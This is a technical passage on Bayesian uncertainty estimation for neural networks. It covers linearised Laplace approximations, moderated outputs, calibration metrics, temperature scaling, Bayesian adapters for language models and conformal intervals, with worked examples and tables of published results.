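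$$P(y\mid x,D)\approx\mathcal N\Bigl(f(x;w_{MP}),\;\frac1\beta+j(x)^{\top}A^{-1}j(x)\Bigr).$$

The noise term is the aleatoric part of the variance, and the term from weight uncertainty is the epistemic part. In the one-weight network with output $w^2$ and target 1.5, the gradient of the output at $w=1$ is 2 and $A^{-1}$ is 0.2. Weight uncertainty therefore contributes $2\times0.2\times2=0.8$ to the variance, and the noise contributes 1.

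The epistemic part differs between inputs because their gradients point in different directions. In the earlier example with four eigenvalues, the posterior variance was 0.010 along one direction and 0.99 along another. If two inputs have gradients of equal length, one along each of these directions, the epistemic error bar is about ten times as wide for the input whose gradient lies along the poorly determined direction.

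The epistemic variance at a training input is always below $1/\beta$, because the target observed there already constrains the prediction, but at a new input it can exceed $1/\beta$. Its average over the training inputs is $\gamma/(\beta N)$, where $\gamma$ is the effective number of parameters. With 100 examples, $\gamma=20$ and $\beta=1$, the average is 0.2.

### Moderated outputs for classification

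For two classes, the network outputs a single score $a$, the logit, and the sigmoid function $S(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ turns it into a probability. Linearisation gives the logit a Gaussian distribution with mean $f(x;w_{MP})$ and variance $s^2=j(x)^{\top}A^{-1}j(x)$. The prediction should average $S$ over that distribution, but the integral has no closed form.

MacKay's solution is to replace the sigmoid with a curve of nearly the same shape. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The curve $\Phi(\kappa a)$ has the same slope as the sigmoid at zero if $\kappa^2=\pi/8$. Since $\Phi(\kappa a')$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable $Z$ lies below $\kappa a'$, averaging it over the logit gives the probability that $Z-\kappa a'$ is negative. This difference is Gaussian with mean $-\kappa a$ and variance $1+\kappa^2s^2$, so the average is $\Phi\bigl(\kappa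 a/\sqrt{1+\kappa^2s^2}\bigr)$. Changing back to the sigmoid gives the moderated output:

$$P(\text{class 1}\mid x,D)\approx S\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

Suppose two inputs both have a logit of 3. The plain network gives each a probability of 0.953. If the first input's logit has a variance of 0.25, the logit shrinks to 2.86 and the probability to 0.946. If the second input's logit has a variance of 4, the logit shrinks to 1.87 and the probability to 0.867, so the predicted chance of error rises from about 5% to 13%. Numerical integration gives 0.947 and 0.870, so the formula is accurate here.

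With two classes, moderation moves a probability towards 0.5 but never past it, so it can change which cases look doubtful, and therefore which ones a system defers, but not which class is more probable. The moderated probability merges the two kinds of uncertainty. A well-determined logit of 1.87 gives the same 0.867, but more training data would not reduce the uncertainty in that case.

With more than two classes, a program can sample the scores repeatedly and average the resulting softmax probabilities, as Laplace-LoRA does. It is faster to shrink each score by its own factor and apply the softmax once.

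### Sampling the weights or linearising the network

In the one-weight example, linearising the network gives a more accurate prediction than sampling weights through the real network, even though sampling avoids the straight-line approximation. The Gauss–Newton posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.2, so the sampled outputs $w^2$ average $1+0.2=1.2$. The linearised prediction is 1, which is closer to the exact posterior's average output of 0.893. Its variance is also closer to the exact value.

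The difference is much larger in the network with output $w_1w_2$ and a hundred targets averaging 1.5. Its output at the most probable weights is 1.49. In the direction where one weight grows and the other shrinks, the Gaussian keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1. A displacement $d$ along it leaves the linearised output at 1.49 but changes the real output to $1.49-d^2/2$. The average of $d^2$ is 1, so the sampled predictions average about 0.99, half a unit below the targets' average, even though the data determine that average to within about 0.1.

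| Network | Prediction | Mean output | Variance from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$, one target | Exact posterior | 0.893 | 0.595 |
| | Linearised | 1 | 0.8 |
| | Sampled | 1.2 | 0.88 |
| $w_1w_2$, a hundred targets | Exact posterior | 1.49 | 0.010 |
| | Linearised | 1.49 | 0.010 |
| | Sampled | 0.99 | 0.51 |

More data would not correct the sampled mean, because it would not narrow the Gaussian in this direction. Most sampled networks underfit, failing to fit even the training data. A large network has many such directions, and the errors from all of them can combine.

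Ritter and colleagues had to deal with the problem in 2018, when they sampled weights from a Kronecker-factored posterior. Their method didn't collapse, and Immer and colleagues attribute this to damping the Kronecker factors, which narrows the posterior, so fewer draws land where the real network behaves badly. Immer and colleagues instead keep the posterior undamped and predict with the linearised network. They compared the options on convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10:

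| Prediction | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable weights only | 91.39% | 80.92% | 0.605 |
| Sampled | 84.42% | 21.74% | 2.114 |
| Sampled, damped posterior | 91.20% | 80.78% | 0.588 |
| Linearised | 92.25% | 81.37% | 0.601 |

Giving every CIFAR-10 class the same probability would produce 10% accuracy and a loss of 2.303, so the sampled predictions were only slightly better than guessing. Linearisation removes the collapse without changing the posterior. Its advantage over the plain network is much smaller, and on CIFAR-10 the damped method had a slightly lower loss.

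Immer and colleagues found a similar pattern on eight small classification problems, using networks with two hidden layers and the full covariance matrix. The linearised predictions had a lower loss than the sampled ones on all eight, but clearly beat the plain network on only two. On a set of handwritten digits, their loss was 0.250, compared with 0.094 for the plain network. Refining the posterior of the linearised network reduced the digit loss only to 0.150.

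Some of the remaining error comes from compressing the covariance. Working with a matrix over training examples instead of weights avoids the compression. A version of this that used only 3,200 CIFAR-10 images but kept all correlations between weights had a loss of 0.555, lower than any method in the table.

Linearised prediction also takes more computation for each new input if there are many classes, because it needs the gradient of every class score. Sampling needs only one forward pass per draw.

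### In a gap between clusters of data

An error bar should widen in a gap between two clusters of training inputs, where the data put little constraint on the function. Whether it does depends on the correlations between the weights, as a small network shows. Let the output be

$$f(x)=b+w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

with a hundred targets at $x=-1$, a hundred at $x=1$, and $\alpha=\beta=1$. The data determine $b+w_1$ and $b+w_2$. Raising $b$ and lowering both other weights by the same amount leaves both sums unchanged but changes the output at $x=0$, which is $b$ alone. The full posterior gives the output a standard deviation of 0.10 at each cluster and 0.58 halfway between them.

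Mean-field variational inference treats the weights as independent, so it cannot represent this trade-off. For this network it gives a standard deviation of 0.12 at the clusters and 0.07 halfway between them, so the error bar is narrowest where there are no data. A Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of $A$ gives the same numbers.

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a general version of this failure. Their proof covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, fixed input weights and independent output weights. If $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, the variance of the output is

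$$\sum_i\operatorname{Var}(w_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(a_i(x)\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(b).$$

Each squared ReLU is a convex function of $x$, so their sum is also convex and cannot be higher between two points than at the higher of the two. When the input weights also varied, Foong and colleagues still observed a convex variance in an experiment but had no proof for that case. Restoring the correlations between the output weights was enough to widen the error bars in the gap, even with the input weights fixed.

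The evidence that linearised Laplace handles gaps in the data well is experimental. For a network with 50 tanh units trained on two clusters of noisy samples from a sine wave, both linearised Laplace and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave narrow error bars at the data and wider ones in the gap. Foong and colleagues left sampled Laplace out of the figure because its error bars would have filled the plot.

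They then built a harder test from standard regression data sets. For each input variable, they sorted the examples by that variable, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the rest. The table gives the average log probability density per test point for networks with one tanh layer on the two data sets where the gaps mattered most. "Random" means that the test points came from the whole range of the data.

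| Method | Energy, random | Energy, gap | Naval, random | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable weights only | −1.12 | −104.5 | 5.48 | −260.3 |
| Mean-field variational | −0.82 | −100.2 | 5.79 | −385.3 |
| Full-covariance variational | −1.76 | −9.2 | 3.37 | 2.2 |
| Sampled Laplace | −2.77 | −14.1 | 3.19 | 2.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |

The mean-field method did about as badly in the gaps as a network with no weight uncertainty. Linearised Laplace avoided the worst failures and remained among the best methods on the random splits. On the other data sets it performed about as well as the mean-field method even in the gaps, so the benefit appears only when the function behaves differently there.

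Foong and colleagues conclude that linearised Laplace is the only method that does well on random splits and avoids catastrophe in the gaps. This seems too favourable given the naval result, where its score fell by 22 nats per point. If the error bars kept their width, that drop corresponds to typical errors of between six and seven predicted standard deviations. Sampled Laplace did better in the naval gap because its error bars are wide everywhere, which also explains its poor scores on the random splits. It lost this advantage with two hidden layers, scoring −52.0 compared with −20.8 for linearised Laplace.

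A follow-up, *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), extended the experiments to five-dimensional inputs. Exact inference in the corresponding Gaussian process gave wider error bars between two clusters of data than at them. Mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout did not, and their error bars were often narrower between the clusters.

The problem may be less severe in deeper networks. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a mean-field network with one layer showed little uncertainty in a gap, while one with three layers of 100 units showed substantial uncertainty, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did. This result came from trying many different balances between the prior and the data, so it shows that deep mean-field networks can represent such uncertainty, but not that ordinary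 training will produce it.

### Far from all the data

A ReLU classifier can make near-certain predictions for inputs unlike any in its training data. The network is made of linear pieces, so an input that moves away from the data in a straight line eventually stays within one piece. There, the logit usually grows linearly with distance, and the plain probability approaches 0 or 1.

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proved that a Gaussian over the weights, even those of the last layer alone, prevents this overconfidence. The gradient of the logit also grows in proportion to the distance, so the standard deviation $s$ grows as fast as the logit $a$. Their ratio therefore approaches a constant, and so does the moderated output. The proof covers two-class ReLU networks with linearised predictions and the moderated-output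 formula.

The theorem guarantees a limit below certainty, but the limit may be very close to it. Let $r$ be the number of posterior standard deviations between zero and the rate at which the logit grows far from the data. As the input moves away from the data, the moderated probability approaches $S(1.6r)$, which is 0.83 for $r=1$ and 0.998 for $r=4$. More training data can determine the rate more precisely and so increase $r$, which means the network can become more confident about inputs that are still nothing like its training data.

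The argument does not apply to tanh units, which level off for large inputs. Both the logit and its error bar normally stop growing beyond some distance from the training data. Immer and colleagues show that the linearised variance of a tanh classifier grows outside the training region on a problem with two inputs, but they observed this only over a limited range.

They also tested convolutional networks on images from a different source than the training data. They measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a foreign image gets a more uncertain prediction than a familiar one, and is 0.5 for guessing. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the foreign images, the AUROC was 0.79 for the plain network, 0.69 for sampled weights and 0.84 for linearised prediction. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, with handwritten digits as the foreign images, it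 was 0.955 for linearised prediction. Sampled weights reached 0.945 despite their much lower accuracy, so a method can detect foreign images well while predicting familiar ones poorly.

### Where linearising fails

The accuracy of a linearised prediction depends on how well a straight line approximates the network. If the target in the one-weight example is 0.5 instead of 1.5, the most probable weight is zero, where the derivative of $w^2$ is also zero. The linearised output is therefore exactly 0 with no epistemic variance, even though there has been only one noisy measurement. Under the exact posterior, the output has a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.52.

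Something similar can happen in a ReLU network. A hidden unit that is off for a new input contributes nothing to the gradient, even if a small change in its weights would switch it on. When the unit switches on as the input changes, its contribution to the gradient appears suddenly, so the error bar can jump even though the prediction remains continuous. Foong and colleagues saw such jumps and used only tanh units for their Laplace results on the standard data sets.

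Linearised outputs can also take impossible values. With the original target of 1.5, the linearised prediction gives negative outputs a probability of about 13%.

Sampling weights and running the real network on each sample avoids all these problems, but the approximate posterior must have the same shape as the true one. For the $w_1w_2$ network, the true posterior is concentrated in a thin curved band around the weights whose product is about 1.5. A Gaussian can't follow this curve, so samples far along its long axis fall outside the band.

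### Curved posteriors

Riemannian methods bend the Gaussian to follow such a band. They measure distance in weight space by how much a step changes the predictions, and update this measure as the weights move. In the $w_1w_2$ network, a straight step of length 1 from $(1.22,1.22)$ to $(1.93,0.51)$ lowers the output from 1.49 to 0.99. A curved path of the same length that keeps the output at 1.49 ends at about $(2.08,0.72)$.

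*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) describes several versions of this idea. Bergamin and colleagues (2023) drew a starting direction from a Gaussian and solved a differential equation to find the curved path from the trained weights. Yu and colleagues (2024) measured distance with the Fisher matrix, which requires determinants that take a lot of computation. Roy and colleagues (2024) replaced the paths with random walks designed so that two weight settings that give the same function lead to the same posterior over functions.

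Solving an equation for every draw takes a lot of computation, so David computes one curved path in advance and builds a tube around it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start at the trained weights and estimate the direction in which the curvature is smallest.
2. Take a short step in that direction, then a correcting step at right angles to it that lowers the loss.
3. Repeat to build a chain of points, and at each point store a few directions of high curvature and the variances along them.
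4. For each draw, choose a random point on the chain and a random displacement across it, and run the real network with those weights.
5. Average the predictions.

David tested the method on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the chain had 40 steps and each prediction averaged 25 draws. The Laplace baseline covered only the last layer, because linearising the whole network would have needed too much memory. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column uses house numbers as the foreign images.

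| Method | Accuracy | Loss, in nats | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable weights only | 74.2% | 1.036 | 0.095 | 0.803 |
| Linearised, last layer | 73.9% | 1.479 | 0.364 | 0.874 |
| Tube | 74.5% | 0.953 | 0.017 | 0.826 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 78.4% | 0.792 | 0.016 | 0.884 |

The tube matched the ensemble's calibration error after a single training run, but the ensemble had better accuracy and loss. The tube was worse than linearised prediction at detecting foreign images, but on CIFAR-10 it was better, with an AUROC of 0.936 compared with 0.912.

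Linearised prediction did badly on CIFAR-100 because it was underconfident. With 73.9% accuracy, overconfidence alone could not produce a calibration error above 0.261. David attributes part of the problem to the formula that shrinks each score separately, which becomes inaccurate when the variances are large. In a separate comparison, drawing scores and averaging the probabilities reduced the loss from 1.42 to 1.28, but this was still higher than the plain network's loss.

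The comparison favours the tube, because David chose its length and width by their loss on validation images. The best width on CIFAR-100 was four times what the curvature implied, so its variance was sixteen times as large. The Laplace baseline used the prior precision with the highest evidence and had no similar adjustment. A linearised posterior with a tuned width would have been a fairer test of whether curvature matters.

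It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from following a curve. David motivates the tube by symmetries, such as doubling one weight and halving another. But moving along an exact symmetry changes no prediction on any input, so it adds no epistemic uncertainty. The useful directions preserve the outputs on the training data but change them on other inputs. A network with 11 million weights can have millions of these directions, and the tube follows one at a time. David argues that the tube's width covers the other flat directions, but the practical algorithm builds the width from the 30 directions with the highest curvature, so it leaves out most flat directions.

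Storing 30 directions for 11 million weights at each of 40 points also takes about 53 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Networks with batch normalisation layers need another pass through some of the training data for every draw, because the sampled weights change the activations that these layers rescale.

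## How well calibrated the estimates are

In David's comparison of image classifiers, the tube and the ensemble had almost the same calibration error, but the ensemble had a much lower loss. Calibration error and loss measure different things, so the ranking of uncertainty methods depends on which one a researcher reports.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Samplawski and colleagues, whose benchmark compares Bayesian methods for language-model adapters, sort the test predictions into 15 bins by confidence, the probability of the most probable class, and compute

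$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{15}\frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_k)-\mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|.$$

$|B_k|$ is the number of predictions in bin $k$, $N$ is the total, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two choices each. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 51 (85%) are right, and 40 with 70% confidence, of which 28 (70%) are right. Weighting each gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the answers gives a calibration error of $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0=0.06$.

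A small test set produces some calibration error by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 500 answers, spread evenly over ten bins with accuracies near 80%, the measured calibration error will average about 0.045. The chance error is smaller when most answers fall into one bin. Even so, a difference of 0.01 between two methods means little on OpenBookQA, a common set of school science questions with 500 test items.

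The negative log-likelihood (NLL), the loss in earlier tables, averages $-\log p$ over the test set, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct answer. The Brier score averages the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the 100 questions, the NLL is 0.540 and the Brier score is 0.333. Lowering the confidence of the 95% answers to 85% would reduce the scores to 0.498 and 0.321. The two scores differ mainly on extreme mistakes. Before averaging, a wrong answer at 99.9999% confidence adds 13.8 to the NLL sum but at most 2 to the Brier sum. A few such mistakes can push the NLL far above 0.69, the value for giving each of two choices 50%.

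Calibration error does not measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 80% on every question and is right 80% of the time has zero calibration error, but its confidence does not help find the mistakes. Another model has the same accuracy and calibration error if it gives 98% on half the questions and gets 49 of 50 right, and gives 62% on the other half and gets 31 of 50 right. The second model's confidence separates easy questions from hard ones, which lowers both the NLL and the Brier score. Its NLL is 0.381, compared with 0.500 for the first model.

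### One temperature for every input

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017, is a simple remedy for overconfidence. It divides every logit by one constant $T$ before the softmax, with $T$ chosen to minimise the NLL on held-out examples. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. Scaling all the logits equally doesn't change which class is most probable, so accuracy stays the same.

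For the 100 questions, the best temperature is about 1.6. It lowers predicted probabilities of 95% to 86% and 70% to 63%, and reduces the calibration error from 0.06 to 0.036. Most of the remaining error comes from the 40 answers that were well calibrated before scaling, because the same temperature applies to both groups.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same constant, so two inputs with identical logits always get identical probabilities. A weight posterior can give them different probabilities, because moderation divides each logit by $\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}$, where $s^2$ is the logit's variance. In the earlier example, with variances of 0.25 and 4, this amounts to a temperature of 1.05 for one input and 1.60 for the other. If the variance were the same for every input, moderation would be equivalent to temperature scaling.

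The separate temperatures improve predictions only if the model misclassifies inputs with a larger $s^2$ more often. They also can't fall below 1, so moderation cannot correct a two-class model that is already underconfident.

### Results on language-model adapters

*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger et al., 2021) revived interest in Laplace methods. It argued that they match more popular alternatives with much less computation, and it came with a software library. Yang and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA on multiple-choice questions and measured accuracy, ECE and NLL, which became the standard test for Bayesian adapters.

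Samplawski and colleagues repeated and extended it in 2026 with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They trained rank-8 adapters four times for each setting. The table shows results for the model with 8 billion weights on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with four choices, and on Winogrande, where the model fills a blank with one of two names. Winogrande has training sets of several sizes, and the table includes results for the small one (640 questions) and the large one (10,234). BLoB is a variational method that learns an independent Gaussian for each weight of one adapter matrix during training.

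| Method | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC NLL | Small Winogrande ECE | Small Winogrande NLL | Large Winogrande ECE | Large Winogrande NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | 91.2% | 0.079 | 0.833 | 0.227 | 2.614 | 0.053 | 0.362 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.2% | 0.028 | 0.277 | 0.126 | 0.583 | 0.058 | 0.369 |
| Dropout | 91.3% | 0.079 | 0.839 | 0.225 | 2.373 | 0.053 | 0.359 |
| Ensemble of ten | 91.7% | 0.065 | 0.640 | 0.198 | 1.803 | 0.052 | 0.358 |
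| Laplace | 87.9% | 0.429 | 0.853 | 0.189 | 0.605 | 0.023 | 0.338 |
| BLoB | 91.7% | 0.030 | 0.258 | 0.108 | 0.613 | 0.035 | 0.356 |

As with David's linearised predictions on CIFAR-100, the calibration error is larger than overconfidence alone could produce, so the Laplace predictions on ARC-Challenge must be severely underconfident. If every bin was underconfident, the average confidence was about 45%. The NLL is close to the plain adapter's, although the plain adapter is overconfident.

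This underconfidence grows with model size. From 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the plain adapter's calibration error on ARC-Challenge falls from 0.363 to 0.057, while the Laplace method's rises from 0.057 to 0.457. The likely cause is that the curvature vanishes when a classifier is confident, which leaves the posterior nearly as wide as the prior. Each run takes 5,000 steps of four examples, or about 18 passes through the 1,119 training questions. That may be enough for a large model to answer nearly all of them with near certainty. The results on the large Winogrande set fit this explanation. Training passes through that set only about twice, and the Laplace method had the lowest NLL of all nine methods at four of the five model sizes.

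Dropout hardly changed the predictions. An ensemble of ten adapters did better, but temperature scaling required only one adapter and reduced the NLL much further than the ensemble did on the two smaller training sets. The Winogrande comparison favours temperature scaling, because the method used 30,164 labelled validation questions, 47 times the size of the small training set, and anyone with that many labels would train on them. Temperature scaling also did well on ARC-Challenge, where it had only 299 validation questions.

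As the Winogrande training set grows, the differences between the methods mostly disappear, and Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when data are scarce. But every run has the same number of steps, so the smallest training set, which has 160 questions, is repeated 125 times. Some of the overconfidence that the Bayesian methods correct may come from this repetition, and stopping earlier might avoid it without extra computation.

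They also criticise the standard tasks. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning barely improves accuracy, so a Bayesian adapter mostly recalibrates predictions the model could already make. On MathVerse, a set of mathematical questions about diagrams, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 50.2% to 51.3%, but the model became much more confident and its NLL rose from 1.75 to 4.76.

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, report better results for a method that learns its posterior during training. It puts a distribution over small matrices, 9 by 9 in the main experiments, that generate the two adapter matrices. On the small Winogrande set, using Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, its calibration error was 0.049, compared with 0.078 for Laplace-LoRA, 0.128 for temperature scaling and 0.308 for the plain adapter. However, Laplace-LoRA had the lower calibration error on four of the six tasks.

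The plain adapter is also a suspiciously weak baseline. Lin and colleagues state that they chose every method's stopping point by its validation NLL, yet the plain adapter's test NLL on this two-choice task is 2.75, about four times what random guessing would give. Bayesian-LoRA's NLL on the same task is 0.79, also worse than guessing, even though its calibration error is small and its accuracy is 71%.

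On harder mathematical problems, where the models wrote out their reasoning, the ranking of the methods was clearer. For a model with 14 billion weights, the calibration error was 0.122 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.107 with temperature scaling, 0.071 with the Laplace method and 0.058 with Bayesian-LoRA. Accuracy was between 49.8% and 51.1% for all four.

### How much comes from tuning the prior precision

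Lowering the prior precision $\alpha$ widens the posterior and makes predictions less confident. Choosing $\alpha$ by validation loss therefore also adjusts average confidence, much as temperature scaling does. A good result does not necessarily mean that the posterior separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

Tuning $\alpha$ mostly changes predictions that depend on directions the data leave undetermined, while a temperature changes all predictions. In the earlier example with four eigenvalues, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance from 0.99 to 9.1 along the direction with eigenvalue 0.01, but hardly changes it along the direction with eigenvalue 100.

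The results of Lin and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a single constant can do:

| Task | Plain adapter NLL | Temperature NLL | Laplace NLL | Share of Laplace's improvement that temperature achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 99% |
| Winogrande, medium | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 98% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 95% |
| BoolQ | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 89% |
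| ARC-Easy | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 85% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 44% |

On five of the six tasks, one constant could account for nearly all of the improvement. The Laplace method is still slightly better on every task, which is some evidence that its input-specific variances help. Lin and colleagues attribute the method's low calibration error on familiar data to "precise temperature tuning", which these numbers make plausible but don't establish. A direct test would be to tune $\alpha$ and $T$ on the same validation data, then give every input the average posterior variance and measure how much worse the predictions become.

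Unlike a Laplace method, which can use the evidence instead, temperature scaling always needs held-out labels.

### Shifted data

Held-out examples from the training distribution are the easiest test of calibration. Lin and colleagues also trained adapters on OpenBookQA and tested them on questions from other datasets. The table gives the calibration errors. The two ARC sets contain similar school science questions, and the last four columns are subjects from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions.

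| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | 0.098 | 0.222 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.384 | 0.352 | 0.342 |
| Dropout | 0.088 | 0.214 | 0.155 | 0.337 | 0.386 | 0.342 | 0.335 |
| Ensemble of checkpoints | 0.047 | 0.177 | 0.121 | 0.291 | 0.325 | 0.321 | 0.290 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.063 | 0.164 | 0.161 | 0.227 | 0.174 |
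| Laplace, last layer | 0.054 | 0.213 | 0.148 | 0.303 | 0.397 | 0.336 | 0.335 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.145 | 0.128 | 0.239 | 0.176 |
| BLoB | 0.038 | 0.096 | 0.055 | 0.126 | 0.223 | 0.253 | 0.164 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.057 | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.111 | 0.204 | 0.165 | 0.129 |

The Laplace posterior over all the adapters stays well calibrated on similar questions, but every method is badly calibrated on the MMLU subjects. On law, the Laplace predictions have an NLL of 1.68, which is worse than the 1.39 from giving each of the four choices 25%. The last-layer version loses nearly all of its advantage over the plain adapter, as one would expect if the uncertainty lies in the features that the earlier layers compute.

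Small differences in this table are not reliable. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, but accuracy on engineering is 44.4% with it and 41.2% for the plain adapter, so the two rows must come from different training runs. Both Laplace versions have a reported spread of zero on the shifted sets, which suggests that each was run only once.

Lin and colleagues explain the large shifts by arguing that a correction fitted after training is a fixed rescaling, which becomes outdated when the data change. The argument is accurate for temperature scaling but less convincing for the Laplace method, whose variances change with the input.

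In a similar test by Samplawski and colleagues, with the smallest Qwen3 model and five MMLU subjects, temperature scaling beat the Laplace method on every subject. Calibration errors were 0.10 to 0.19 for temperature scaling and 0.18 to 0.29 for Laplace. The advantage of Laplace over temperature scaling under shift therefore depends on the model and the implementation.

They also added noise to radiology images and tested a model on yes-or-no questions about them. When the noise was strongest, plain adapters still assigned high confidence to their wrong answers, while the Laplace method and the variational methods assigned much lower confidence to theirs. Temperature scaling did about as well. However, the measure covers only wrong answers, so a method that lowers confidence everywhere does well without distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

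A posterior can separate the two kinds of uncertainty, which temperature scaling cannot do. Active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next, uses this separation. Samplawski and colleagues scored each unlabelled example by the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the sampled predictions. Entropy is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. If every sampled adapter assigns an answer a probability of 50%, the score is zero because the predictions are all the same. If half assign it 95% and half 5%, the average is still 50%, but the score is 0.49 nats, and a label would settle the disagreement.

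When training started with ten labelled examples and added ten at a time, all the Bayesian methods except Laplace reached a lower NLL than the plain adapter. Samplawski's group suspects that Laplace's curvature estimate is poor with so few examples. The plain and temperature-scaled adapters chose examples by total entropy, while the Bayesian methods used a different rule, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the posterior.

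### Time and memory

Temperature scaling adds one division per score. In measurements by Lin and colleagues, fitting the Laplace posterior added about 12% to training time, but each prediction then took 4.4 times as long as with a plain adapter. Predictions took 1.9 times as long with the last-layer version, 2.8 times as long with Bayesian-LoRA using four samples, and 4 times as long with dropout using four samples. An ensemble of three separately trained adapters tripled both training and prediction time.

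Lin and colleagues found that the Laplace method raised peak memory by less than 1%, apparently during training. Samplawski and colleagues found that it needed far more memory than any other method during prediction, and that the gap widened with model size. At that stage, linearisation requires the gradient of every answer's score. Methods that run their sampled adapters one after another take more time than a plain adapter but need no more memory.

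### What a weight posterior leaves out

A posterior over weights assumes that some setting of the weights describes the data. Suppose we fit a straight line to 10,000 points on the curve $y=x^2$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. The best fit is the flat line $y=1/3$. At $x=1$ its error is 0.67, but the epistemic standard deviation is only 0.006 and would shrink further with more data. Maximising the evidence treats the misfit as noise with a standard deviation of 0.30. This widens the error bars, but the curve at $x=1$ is still always more than two standard deviations from the line.

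If annotators consistently make the same mistake in the training labels, more examples make the posterior more certain of that mistake. Errors in the test labels also distort measured calibration. Suppose a model answers two-choice questions with 95% confidence and is right on 95% of them. If 10% of the recorded answers are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is 86% and its measured calibration error is 0.09 instead of zero. Samplawski and colleagues used a revised edition of MMLU because the original had known problems.

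Nor does a posterior account for changes after training, such as the department's move in MacKay's energy data.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that holds even if the network, the prior and the posterior are all wrong. It uses a separate calibration set to find how wide the intervals have to be. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CLAPS*, combine it with a last-layer Laplace approximation for regression:

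1. Train a network that outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a noise variance $h^2(x)$ for each input.
2. Fit a Gaussian over the last layer's weights. With $\phi(x)$ for the inputs to that layer, its precision is $A=\alpha I+\sum_i\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top}/h^2(x_i)$, the usual Gauss–Newton form with a separate noise precision for each example.
3. Add the two variances, $v(x)=h^2(x)+\phi(x)^{\top}A^{-1}\phi(x)$.
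4. On $n$ calibration examples that training did not use, compute the scores $|y-\mu(x)|/\sqrt{v(x)}$ and sort them.
5. For 90% intervals, let $q$ be the score at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, and predict $\mu(x)\pm q\sqrt{v(x)}$.

With 99 calibration examples, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally probable, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than $q$, and the interval contains the target whenever it is. The only assumption about $v(x)$ is that it was fixed before calibration. With fewer than nine calibration examples, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, so the interval is infinitely wide.

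The 90% is an average over new examples and over possible calibration sets. For one particular set of 99, the true proportion of new targets that fall inside their intervals is typically between 87% and 93%. The guarantee does not apply to each input or group separately, so intervals that always contain the target for 90% of patients and never for the other 10% would satisfy it. The guarantee no longer holds if the data change after calibration. The training data may come from a different distribution, however, because only the calibration and new examples need to be exchangeable.

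In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, average coverage hid poor coverage in a region with few training examples. Constant-width intervals contained 89.9% of all targets but only 84.0% of those in that region. Intervals based on the noise output $h^2(x)$ alone contained 90.2% there, and adding the posterior variance changed this to 89.9%. Training had apparently already made the noise output large where the network fitted badly, so "noise" in such a model can include error that more data would remove.

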